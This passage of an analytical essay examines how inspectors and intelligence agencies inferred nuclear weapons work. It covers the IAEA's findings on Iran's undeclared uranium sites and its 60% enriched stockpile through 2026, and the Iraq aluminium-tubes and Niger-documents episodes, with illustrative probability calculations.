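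Sabotage is conceivable. Israeli agents had emptied one warehouse in Tehran and could presumably have scattered dust in another, and Netanyahu publicly identified Turquzabad in September 2018, before inspectors took samples there. The Agency asked whether the site's many security cameras had recorded anything. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after the publicity, but the Agency had found earlier photographs of them, including some from Iranian media. Iran denied that such photographs existed in its media and complained that the Agency had never shown it the photographs.

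The uranium itself is better evidence against sabotage. Some particles at Turquzabad had the same proportions of two uncommon isotopes as the material that Iran had used to make uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. Nearly all of that material came from a single foreign supplier. A saboteur would have needed uranium from the same source, or a very good imitation, and the laboratory's remaining stock had been under Agency seal since 2003. (The supplier might have had more.)

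Iran said it had received no information about this match before the report. The Agency said it had told Iran, but acknowledged that it had done so only recently and that Iran might need more time to answer. Iran also pointed out that the Agency could not explain some particles at Turquzabad enriched to as much as 18%. These particles don't fit easily with the site having stored equipment from a plant that processed only natural uranium, but they don't help explain the particles that match the laboratory.

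### Following the uranium

A small discrepancy in the laboratory's uranium accounts looked serious, then trivial, then serious again. Iran admitted its experiments there only in 2003. Inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the leftover waste, so they relied on Iran's figure and sealed the material. In August 2011 they measured 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. US ambassador Glyn Davies suggested that the discrepancy might be connected to weapons work, and cited information that Iran's military programme had possessed kilograms of uranium metal.

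In *The Case of the “Missing” 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium*, the physicist Yousaf Butt (2014) argued that the Agency and the Americans had created a scandal out of nothing. He wrote that nothing could have gone missing from sealed drums, that uranium in mixed waste is notoriously hard to measure, and that the gap was only about 0.2% of a significant quantity of natural uranium. The small size of the gap matters less than it seems to, because experiments can use far less material than a bomb. The Jerusalem Post's *UN may lower estimate of missing Iran uranium* cited experts who similarly thought the metal might be useful in weapons research, though there was too little of it for a bomb. The Agency reassessed the waste in 2014 with a better technique and found the gap to be within measurement error, according to its 2015 verdict.

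In March 2022 Iran moved the material to a conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved it, which made it much easier to measure. The laboratory's uranium also had a characteristic level of the isotope uranium-236, while other uranium in the tanks had none. The IAEA could therefore work out how much of the dissolved uranium had come from the laboratory. In simplified form:

uranium from the laboratory = total uranium in the tanks × (uranium-236 level in the tanks ÷ uranium-236 level in the laboratory's material)

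Suppose, with invented numbers, the tanks held 100 kg and the level was 90% of the laboratory's. Then 90 kg came from the laboratory and 10 kg from somewhere else. If Iran had declared that it sent 100 kg from the laboratory, 10 kg would be missing even though the total looked right.

The Agency found a discrepancy far larger than measurement error could explain. Iran said that uranium from earlier work had been left in the tanks, as often happens at the plant. Leftover uranium could explain the extra uranium, but not why there was too little from the laboratory. In February 2024 Iran corrected the plant's accounts, but then the laboratory's accounts no longer balanced. Iran withdrew the correction in October.

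Butt was probably right that nothing had left the drums after 2003. But a seal cannot show that the original declaration was correct, and the Agency concluded that the error was in Iran's declaration that year. Iran repeated the argument about seals in 2025, and the argument has the same weakness.

The Agency also concluded that an institute at Lavisan-Shian had about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal in 2002 and 2003, which is separate from the 19.8 kg gap. It traced the metal to the laboratory mainly by comparing an analysis in its own information with one that Iran had supplied in 2003. It now thinks Iran had more than 10 kg, because of the uranium missing from the accounts. Inspectors looked at the laboratory for a metal disc they knew from a photograph. They did not find it, but could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and added it to the declared stock.

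Davies's suspicion now looks better founded than Butt's dismissal of it, although the 2011 measurement was too imprecise to support either view. Even the improved accounts show only that uranium is missing. The Agency concluded that Iran used some of the metal to make parts for starting a chain reaction, but that conclusion depends on other information, much of which Iran says came from Israel.

### What cleared ground can show

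According to the IAEA, Iran demolished structures or cleared ground at all four sites. Iran had an ordinary explanation for each. It said that Lavisan-Shian made way for an expressway, that it had repurposed one building at Varamin, that a tenant had tidied up Turquzabad for the landlord, and that scrap thieves had pulled down an abandoned building at Marivan.

The timing makes some of these explanations less plausible. Demolition at the Marivan support area began in July 2019, immediately after the Agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. In August 2020 inspectors visited the nearby test area but could not enter the bunker, and Iran demolished it within months. But Iran cleared Varamin in early 2004, 15 years before the Agency asked about it, so that clearance can't have been a response to the Agency's questions about the site. It does fit the Agency's earlier account of how Iran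 closed down the AMAD Plan.

Suspicious timing is evidence that a state is hiding something, but not of what it is hiding. Suppose a state would clear a site 80% of the time if it had done weapons work there, 70% of the time if it had only processed undeclared uranium for a civil programme, and 10% of the time if it had nothing to hide. Clearing the site makes weapons work eight times more likely relative to an innocent history, but only about 1.1 times more likely relative to undeclared civil work. (The figures are invented, but a state that had broken its safeguards agreement would have good reason to hide the evidence whatever the uranium was for.)

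What Iran kept may be more informative. The Agency reported that the staff who closed Varamin packed its contents into 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as "essential". It thinks the containers ended up at Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. Storing essential equipment for years suggests that somebody wanted to be able to use it again. But Iran would also have found it awkward to get rid of contaminated equipment it had never declared, which could explain part of the delay.

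Clearing a site does not always remove the evidence. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin 16 years after the demolition. Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in Syria in 2007, and the Syrian government later cleared the site. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples taken in 2024 at a related location contained uranium particles, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate. After that government fell, its successor gave inspectors unrestricted access and later declared more nuclear material, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Such particles can show which process someone carried out, but inspectors still have to infer why.

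### How the 2015 findings held up

| Subject | 2015 | 2025 | How the earlier finding looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | A structure "suitable for the coordination" of relevant work | Three of the sites belonged to an undeclared structured programme | Held, with firmer wording |
| Secret uranium processing | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared | A pilot plant at Varamin | Wrong, if the Agency is right about Varamin |
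| Uranium metal | Any secret stock too small to show up in the accounts | About 10 kg of undeclared metal, and more unaccounted for | Too mild |
| Component that starts the chain reaction | No conclusion | Iran made it and tested it at least twice | A gap, which Iran says the Agency filled with forgeries |
| Explosive tests | Iran had technology relevant to a nuclear device and a few other uses | Several tests at Marivan, four with a full-size system for compressing a weapon's core | Too mild, but Iran disputes the new finding |
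| Overall progress | Nothing beyond studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities | Not directly reassessed | Disputed |
| Recent work | No credible indications after 2009 | No credible indications of a continuing structured programme | Held, but the Agency had missed the store at Turquzabad |

The Agency's view changed most clearly on uranium processing. In 2015 it concluded that the Gchine mine could not have produced much uranium before 2006, but it now thinks the mine supplied Varamin before 2004. Both could be true, because Varamin was a pilot plant and needed little ore. The plant also makes the green salt papers more believable, since the Agency thinks Varamin may have made that compound on a laboratory scale. The technical mistakes in the papers remain unexplained.

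If the Agency is right about Turquzabad, Iran was storing nuclear material or contaminated equipment in Tehran when the Agency wrote in 2015 that it had no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle. The statement accurately described what the Agency knew. But it gave less assurance than many readers took from it, because the Agency was unlikely to find a few containers that nobody had told it about.

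It is harder to say whether Iran had gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies". Four full-size explosive tests seem like more than a study, though the 2015 wording also covered acquiring "capabilities". The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) used the archive to argue that Iran had done more testing at Parchin than the Agency had understood, but the 2025 report did not discuss the building there again.

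The new evidence is strongest on undeclared uranium, where inspectors had particles and their own measurements. It is weaker on weapons work, because inspectors took no samples at Lavisan-Shian, and the depleted uranium at Marivan came from the support area rather than the place where Iran allegedly tested explosives. The documents led inspectors to real contamination at Varamin and Turquzabad, which makes them more credible as a whole but doesn't authenticate each page.

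### Was the matter already closed?

Iran objected that the Board had closed these issues in December 2015. It also complained that the Agency had returned to Lavisan-Shian and Marivan after saying both were no longer outstanding, and had published several new claims without first raising them with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* replied that the Agency was accounting for nuclear material and had not reopened its investigation of past weapons work. Iran could answer the Agency's questions without admitting to such work.

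Iran had accepted this distinction. In a joint statement in August 2020, Iran and the Agency confirmed that, in the context of the 2015 resolution, the questions concerned only nuclear material and activities subject to safeguards. The Board's decision to stop considering past weapons work could not excuse Iran from declaring its uranium. But the 2025 report also discussed explosive tests in some detail, so Iran had reason to feel that the old case had been reopened. The Agency could hardly have left the tests out, because they were its main explanation of where some of the uranium had gone.

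On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, as AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board based its finding on Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that any diversion had happened.

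The Board put off formally reporting Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, when it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the new resolution a "political tool", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### No sign of a continuing programme

In the 2025 report, the Agency also said it had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme of the kind it had described, a finding that Iran readily quoted. The Arms Control Association noted that US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view, and that evidence of what Iran did before 2004 does not show whether it intends to build a weapon in future.

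Albright and colleagues objected to the word "structured". They think Iran's weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better-hidden form. The Agency's sentence does not rule this out, but that is not evidence that such work was going on. The Agency was also less likely to notice such work in 2025 than from 2016 to early 2021, when Iran was applying the Additional Protocol.

Alongside this finding, the IAEA mentioned that Iran's highest officials had said using nuclear weapons was incompatible with Islamic law, and that former senior officials had repeatedly said Iran had everything it needed to make a nuclear weapon. Iran objected that the former officials were giving personal views, but cited its Supreme Leader's religious ruling as evidence of peaceful aims. A government planning a weapon could easily give the same assurance, and a government that only wanted to deter an attack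 might welcome boasts from former officials.

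## Iran: capability without a known decision to build

The archive and the uranium particles are mainly evidence about work Iran did before 2004. It is harder to infer what Iran's leaders have wanted since then. US intelligence agencies tried to do so in November 2007, in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of written judgement. In the published part, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), they judged "with high confidence" that Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons.

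The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, and they did not know whether it currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. Two years earlier they had said with high confidence that Iran was "determined" to do so.

### The footnote

In a footnote to that first sentence, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and covert work on uranium conversion and enrichment. They excluded Iran's declared civil work on both. Iran had resumed enrichment in January 2006 and was installing more centrifuges at Natanz, but neither counted as part of a weapons programme. Under this definition, a country could halt its programme while still learning to make the material a weapon needs.

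The agencies' view of Iran's capability had hardly changed. They still expected Iran to be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in roughly the first half of the 2010s.

*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the halt came to lead the document. A draft from June 2007 essentially repeated the 2005 judgement. New intelligence then made the analysts review all the evidence again, and they checked whether Iran had planted the new material. The agency heads put the halt first because it was the biggest change, and new standards required analysts to point out changes. They did not expect the document to be published and were writing for officials who knew the subject. But President George W. Bush declassified the main findings within days, partly because he expected them to leak.

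Few people noticed the footnote. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush thought it weakened support abroad for new sanctions. Yet the UN had imposed the existing sanctions in response to Iran's declared enrichment, which the agencies had not judged harmless.

The definition is easier to defend than the headline. If the agencies had counted an inspected civil plant as part of a weapons programme, they would have assumed the intent they were trying to establish. They also thought Iran would probably make uranium for a weapon in secret plants rather than declared ones. But Treverton points out that the published findings never explained that how soon Iran could have a bomb would depend on the supply of material rather than the design work. A headline saying that Iran had stopped designing a weapon but was still learning to make the material for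 one would have fitted the same evidence and misled fewer people.

Some critics asked how quickly the agencies would notice a restart if they had needed four years to notice the halt. This was a fair question, and the National Intelligence Council was unsure it would notice a restart quickly.

### Hedging

Analysts call it hedging when a government keeps open the option of building a bomb. The government builds the plants, trains the people and perhaps collects the material it would need, but does not take the last steps. It gains some deterrence and bargaining power while avoiding some of the drawbacks of having a bomb.

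Hedging is hard to detect because the leader may not have decided whether to build a weapon, and may not know in advance what he will decide. A spy who had read every paper in the leader's office could correctly report that there was no order to build one, and the leader could give that order the next day.

A government can also make a conditional decision, such as to build a weapon if attacked. In 2007 the US agencies could not tell whether Iran had already set "specific deadlines or criteria" for restarting its programme. Under such a plan, the leaders would already have decided, but inspectors might see no new weapons work until the condition was met.

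Predictions of intent also depend on who is in charge. Treverton quotes a US estimate from 1974, when the shah, an American ally, ruled Iran. The estimate expressed "no doubt" that Iran would follow other countries, particularly India, into weapons development if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s. He lost power in 1979 and died the next year, so the prediction could not be tested.

By 2012 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, was telling Congress that Iran was keeping its options open and that the agencies did not know if it would eventually decide to build nuclear weapons. This was probably accurate, but it would be just as accurate for a country ten years from a bomb as for one a few months away.

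Outsiders can get further by estimating how much warning they would have after a decision:

warning time = time from decision to weapon − time to notice the decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would need 24 months to build a weapon and outsiders would need six months to notice, leaving them 18 months to respond. If the state stockpiled material and cut its build time to eight months, while the loss of inspectors raised the time to notice to eight months, outsiders would have no time to respond, even if the state's intentions had not changed.

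### The uranium enriched to 60%

Iran shortened the first of these times by stockpiling highly enriched uranium. By the Agency's estimate it had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 17 May 2025. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For highly enriched uranium, the Agency's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the calculation is:

408.6 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 9.8 significant quantities

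The stock was still growing, and the IAEA later estimated that it had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June, or about 10.6 significant quantities. In Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025), Grossi likewise says the stock would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran would still have had to do the weaponization work.

Iran has no obvious civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%. Its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran said in 2021 that it wanted the 60% material to make medical isotopes, but its hospitals would need far less than it accumulated. The IAEA notes that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced and accumulated highly enriched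 uranium.

Iran correctly replies that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60%. The treaty sets no upper limit, and Iran had declared the material to the Agency. The much lower limit in the 2015 deal was a voluntary commitment, and the United States had left that deal before Iran exceeded it. But this does not explain why Iran wanted the uranium. Even Foster's 1968 list of permitted activities covered stockpiling only for a peaceful programme, so it still matters whether such a programme needed uranium enriched to 60%.

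The lack of a civilian need does not prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Iran started enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz and during talks on reviving the nuclear deal, so it may have wanted something to bargain with. The head of Iran's security council has since insisted that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. That counts slightly against the bargaining explanation, though negotiators often refuse to give something up until they are offered enough in return.

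Suppose that 80% of states that had decided to build a weapon would accumulate such a stock, along with 60% of states that were hedging or wanted a bargaining chip, and 2% of states with only civilian aims. The stock would then make a decision to build 40 times more likely relative to purely civilian aims, but only about 1.3 times more likely relative to hedging or bargaining. (These figures are invented, but the gap between the two ratios would probably survive most reasonable changes to them.)

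### What each side inferred from in 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) reports that she also warned that people inside the regime were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, which she thought had probably emboldened those who wanted them.

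Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* quotes Netanyahu as saying that Iran, if not stopped, could produce a weapon "in a very short time". This claim about capability is compatible with Gabbard's claim about a decision. But he also said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into a weapon, which is much harder to reconcile with the US assessment. Outsiders could not test this second claim because it rested on secret intelligence.

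Grossi took a third position, saying in Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program* that Iran had enough material for several warheads but that the Agency had no "tangible proof" of a programme or plan to make a nuclear weapon. He also said elsewhere that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

| Who | What they concluded | What they were inferring from | What they could easily get wrong |
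|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Khamenei had not authorized a weapon | Secret intelligence, presumably about leaders' orders and the work that would follow from them | A very recent or conditional decision |
| Israel's government | Iran could build a weapon quickly and had begun taking steps towards one | The uranium stock, and secret intelligence about weapons work | Research that kept the option open without an order to build |
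| The Agency | No proof of a weapons programme | Inspections, and information from member states | A small team working without nuclear material |

Grossi went further that October, when he told Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, that there was no weapons programme "because we have been inspecting". His more limited statement in June was better supported. Inspections of uranium can easily miss a small design team, and by October the inspectors had not seen the 60% stock for four months. He acknowledged in the same interview that doubts grow when inspectors are absent.

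The governments also had different reasons to act. Israel's leaders may fear overlooking an Iranian bomb so much that they would attack on a 10% chance of one, while another government might want to be nearly certain first. Israel's decision to attack is therefore poor evidence of how strong its intelligence was.

### Two wars and a plant nobody has inspected

The United States joined the attack on 22 June 2025 and bombed three nuclear facilities. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month because it considered Iran unsafe for them. Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors visited Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, but none of the bombed ones.

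The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. The White House said the next day that Iran had posed an "imminent nuclear threat". According to Global News, some officials had said before the war that Iran was weeks from a weapon. Joe Kent, who ran the US counterterrorism centre, resigned and said there had been no imminent threat. Gabbard told senators that intelligence agencies were not responsible for deciding what was imminent (The National, *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible for saying if Iran was an imminent threat'*, 2026).

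US officials also gave inconsistent accounts of what Iran had done between the two wars. In written testimony, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. But when she spoke, she said Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). In their joint assessment, ODNI (2026), the agencies wrote that Iran was "intending to try to recover". The three statements are not strictly contradictory, because a country can intend to rebuild before it starts, and it can repair other buildings without restoring enrichment. But they could give quite different impressions of how active Iran had been.

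The best-known judgement by US agencies about Iran's intentions was that Khamenei had not authorized a weapon. His death also made that judgement out of date, because his successors may think differently, particularly after two wars. Gabbard wrote that the agencies were watching for early signs of whether the current or any new leadership would authorize a weapons programme. When asked at the Milken Institute (2026) in May whether the war had prevented an Iranian bomb, Grossi answered "yes and no".

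In June 2026 an interim deal between the United States and Iran briefly seemed likely to bring inspectors back. Grossi signalled that they would visit enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports. The Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

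The Agency was also worried about an enrichment plant it had never seen. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in 2025.

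This plant matters more because the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), so it cannot easily estimate what the new plant could do. Iran's declaration is slight evidence against a secret bomb plant, since a government would probably not announce a plant it wanted to keep secret. But Iran may have announced it to protest against the Board's vote, and the declaration gives little assurance if nobody can find the plant.

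### Refusing inspectors under threat of attack

The threat of attack gives Iran a reason to shut inspectors out of its uranium stores even if it has nothing to hide, so the refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in peacetime. In November 2026, Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the Agency to protect confidential information.

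This worry is not absurd. An inspection that found the uranium would also tell the Agency where it was, and a leak could help an attacker. Two news agencies saw the Agency's confidential November report on the day it went to member states. (The report did not give the uranium's location, and its disclosure does not show that inspectors leak more sensitive details.)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has diverted some of its uranium towards a weapon, and a 90% chance that it would refuse inspections if it had. In peacetime, an innocent state might refuse only 10% of the time, so a refusal would raise the chance of diversion to about 69%. If repeated attacks would make an innocent state refuse 70% of the time, the same refusal would raise it only to about 24%.

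Iran's selective cooperation with inspectors also does not show whether it has decided to build a weapon. Iran has let them into Bushehr, which is undamaged and has no highly enriched uranium to hide. A government might cooperate selectively because it feared another attack or because it was concealing uranium. A hedging government has a further motive, because uncertainty about its uranium stock could deter an enemy or win better terms in a deal.

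Iran has tied inspections to diplomacy as well as to safety. In September 2026 its ambassador, Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Today. Two months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). If Grossi is right, Najafi's explanation is weak, but fear of attack and a wish to bargain could still explain the refusal.

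It would be more suspicious if Iran kept refusing after it had a final agreement and credible protection from attack. That test has not yet been possible. On 7 December 2026, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had said there were no inspectors in the country and that its new leader had not authorized negotiations. Eslami also said Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations.

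## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and one wrongly inferred in 2002

Iran has never disclosed enough for outsiders to judge whether the Agency's inferences were right. In Iraq, two wars gave investigators the access to check what outsiders had believed. They found that before 1991 foreign governments and the Agency had missed most of a large nuclear weapons programme. In 2002, partly because of that mistake, US intelligence agencies inferred a programme that did not exist.

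### A secret programme in an inspected country

In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the NPT and was "outwardly in full compliance" with its safeguards obligations, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA*. Inspectors found the nuclear material at its declared sites in order, but had no routine access to anything else.

The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret after Israel destroyed one of its reactors in 1981. By the end of the decade, Iraq was building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, developing centrifuges at another site with help from German engineers, and constructing a complex at Al Athir to design and assemble weapons. The group put the programme's staff at several thousand by early 1991, while the Washington Institute gives about 20,000.

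Iraq's declared material was in order because the secret programme did not yet need it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make one weapon from safeguarded reactor fuel. Ordinary accounting could have caught this diversion, but technical problems and then the war stopped Iraq first.

US intelligence did little better than the inspectors. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report, recounts that in November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. They had treated their failure to see a programme as evidence that Iraq did not have one, although they had little chance of seeing it.

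The Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers after the war. The IAEA later recalled that, despite years of speculation in the press, there had been "no hard information" to guide them. Iraq left the secret programme out of its first declaration, in April 1991. The following month Hussein Kamil, who ran its military industries, ordered staff to hide documents and equipment. Inspectors seized parts of the enrichment machinery that summer, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme.

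Even then Iraq denied that the programme was for weapons. On 7 July 1991 its foreign minister sent the UN an account of what he called its "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. According to the FAS history of the inspections, Iraq said Al Athir produced materials and did not admit until 21 October that it had also built the site for weaponization. It disclosed much more after Kamil defected in August 1995. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, lists Iraq, Libya and South Africa as countries whose plans for nuclear weapons had reached an advanced stage, though only South Africa had built any.

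Some tips from governments turned out to be wrong. On one inspection, the Agency looked for an underground reactor that Iraq had allegedly built to make plutonium. It found no sign of one, according to a United Nations document.

The Agency concluded that it had to search for undeclared activity to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. Jacques Baute, a French nuclear scientist who led the Agency's Iraq team, argued in an article for the IAEA that inspectors with these powers could have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, which inspectors already visited. It is less clear that they would have found the centrifuge site in a Baghdad suburb, which even the 1991 bombing campaign missed.

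### The order for aluminium tubes

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. For the next four years the IAEA could only make yearly checks on the uranium it had left there under seal, as it reported in January 2003. US agencies worried that Iraq would use the inspectors' absence to restart its nuclear programme, but in December 2000 they still judged that it had taken no major steps to do so.

Early in 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. Foreign authorities later seized a shipment. National Review reported that the Iraqi agent tried to get it released by saying the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon. This was almost certainly a lie, but he had a reason to lie whatever the tubes were for, because UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing them for any purpose.

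The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. It argued that the tubes were close in size to the rotors in two old designs, and that they were far better made and far more expensive than tubes for an ordinary weapon needed to be. The CIA became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, said the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

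The Energy Department, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its specialists accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors, but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good ones. To use them, Iraq would have had to abandon the much better centrifuge it had worked on with German help before 1991 for a design that nobody had used successfully on a large scale. Iraq was also ordering enough tubes for far more centrifuges than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. The department thought the tubes were for a small artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from an Italian one. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

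In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate sided with the CIA and judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Most agencies called the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy "compelling evidence" of this, but nearly every feature that supposedly pointed to centrifuges also fitted artillery rockets.

| Feature | Why it seemed to point to centrifuges | Why it also fitted rockets |
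|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Seemed needlessly strong for a rocket | Iraq had declared using it in rockets in 1996, and at least 14 other countries did the same |
| Thick walls | Seemed wrong for a rocket, and resembled one early rotor design | Exactly the same as in Iraq's existing rockets |
| Strict manufacturing limits | Seemed excessive for a rocket | Inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often ask for more precision than they need |
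| Price of up to $17.50 each | Suggested a project of national importance | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict limits |
| Secret purchasing | Matched how Iraq had bought nuclear equipment | Sanctions banned the purchase whatever its purpose |
| Saddam Hussein's reported interest | Suggested a high priority | A leader can also take an interest in rockets, and the report came from one disputed source |

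The agencies all agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this to policymakers. But the agencies disagreed about why Iraq had ordered them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rocket factory running short had a 60% chance of reordering the tube it had used before, and that a centrifuge team choosing its own design had a 3% chance of settling on that tube. The order would then be 20 times more likely if the tubes were for rockets, and it would hardly matter that they could also be used in centrifuges.

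Evidence that the tubes matched the rockets was available at the time. The Agency had recorded Iraq's use of the rockets, and the Energy Department had circulated their dimensions in August 2001. The Army's two main rocket analysts said they had not known the dimensions, so they had given the opinion that reassured the CIA without making the most important comparison. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but in early September 2002 the CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

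The CIA paid contractors to test whether the tubes could withstand spinning at high speed. The contractors reported failures, which the CIA blamed on the test equipment, and the Energy Department rejected the corrected results. Even a clear success would have shown only that the tubes were strong enough, and rocket bodies also have to be strong.

### What inspectors found at the rocket factory

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, according to the United Nations. The Agency could then investigate the rocket explanation directly. Iraq handed over design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples, and inspectors interviewed the people involved.

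The strict manufacturing tolerances were the hardest feature to explain. Inspectors learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and the project stalled for long periods. Several committees took it up in turn, and each changed the specifications. Inspectors matched these changes to Iraq's later requests to suppliers. They also saw the factory making rockets from its older tubes, many of which had corroded because Iraq had stored them outdoors. The corrosion explained why the new orders asked for a protective coating.

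Iraq's explanation was therefore much easier to check than the one Iran later gave for its detonators. Iran listed accidents that might have prompted the work, whereas Iraq had dated minutes showing who had decided what, and these had to agree with purchase orders that foreign governments had already seen. The minutes could have been forged, but it would have been harder to make them fit both years of orders and a working factory.

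ElBaradei reported the results to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The Agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. It concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to make them work in centrifuges.

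Iraq had signed a contract for equipment to make magnets, which centrifuges can use, and the Agency thought Iraq probably had the expertise to make suitable ones. But none of the magnets that Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge, and the ones it had bought earlier went into missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. ElBaradei said that the Agency would keep investigating both the tubes and the magnets.

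The CIA continued to tell policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably a cover story, and the United States invaded less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement.

### The Niger documents

In the same statement, ElBaradei said that documents describing an Iraqi agreement to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger were "not authentic". A foreign intelligence service had passed reports of the deal to the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002, including what it called the verbatim text of the agreement. President Bush mentioned Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003.

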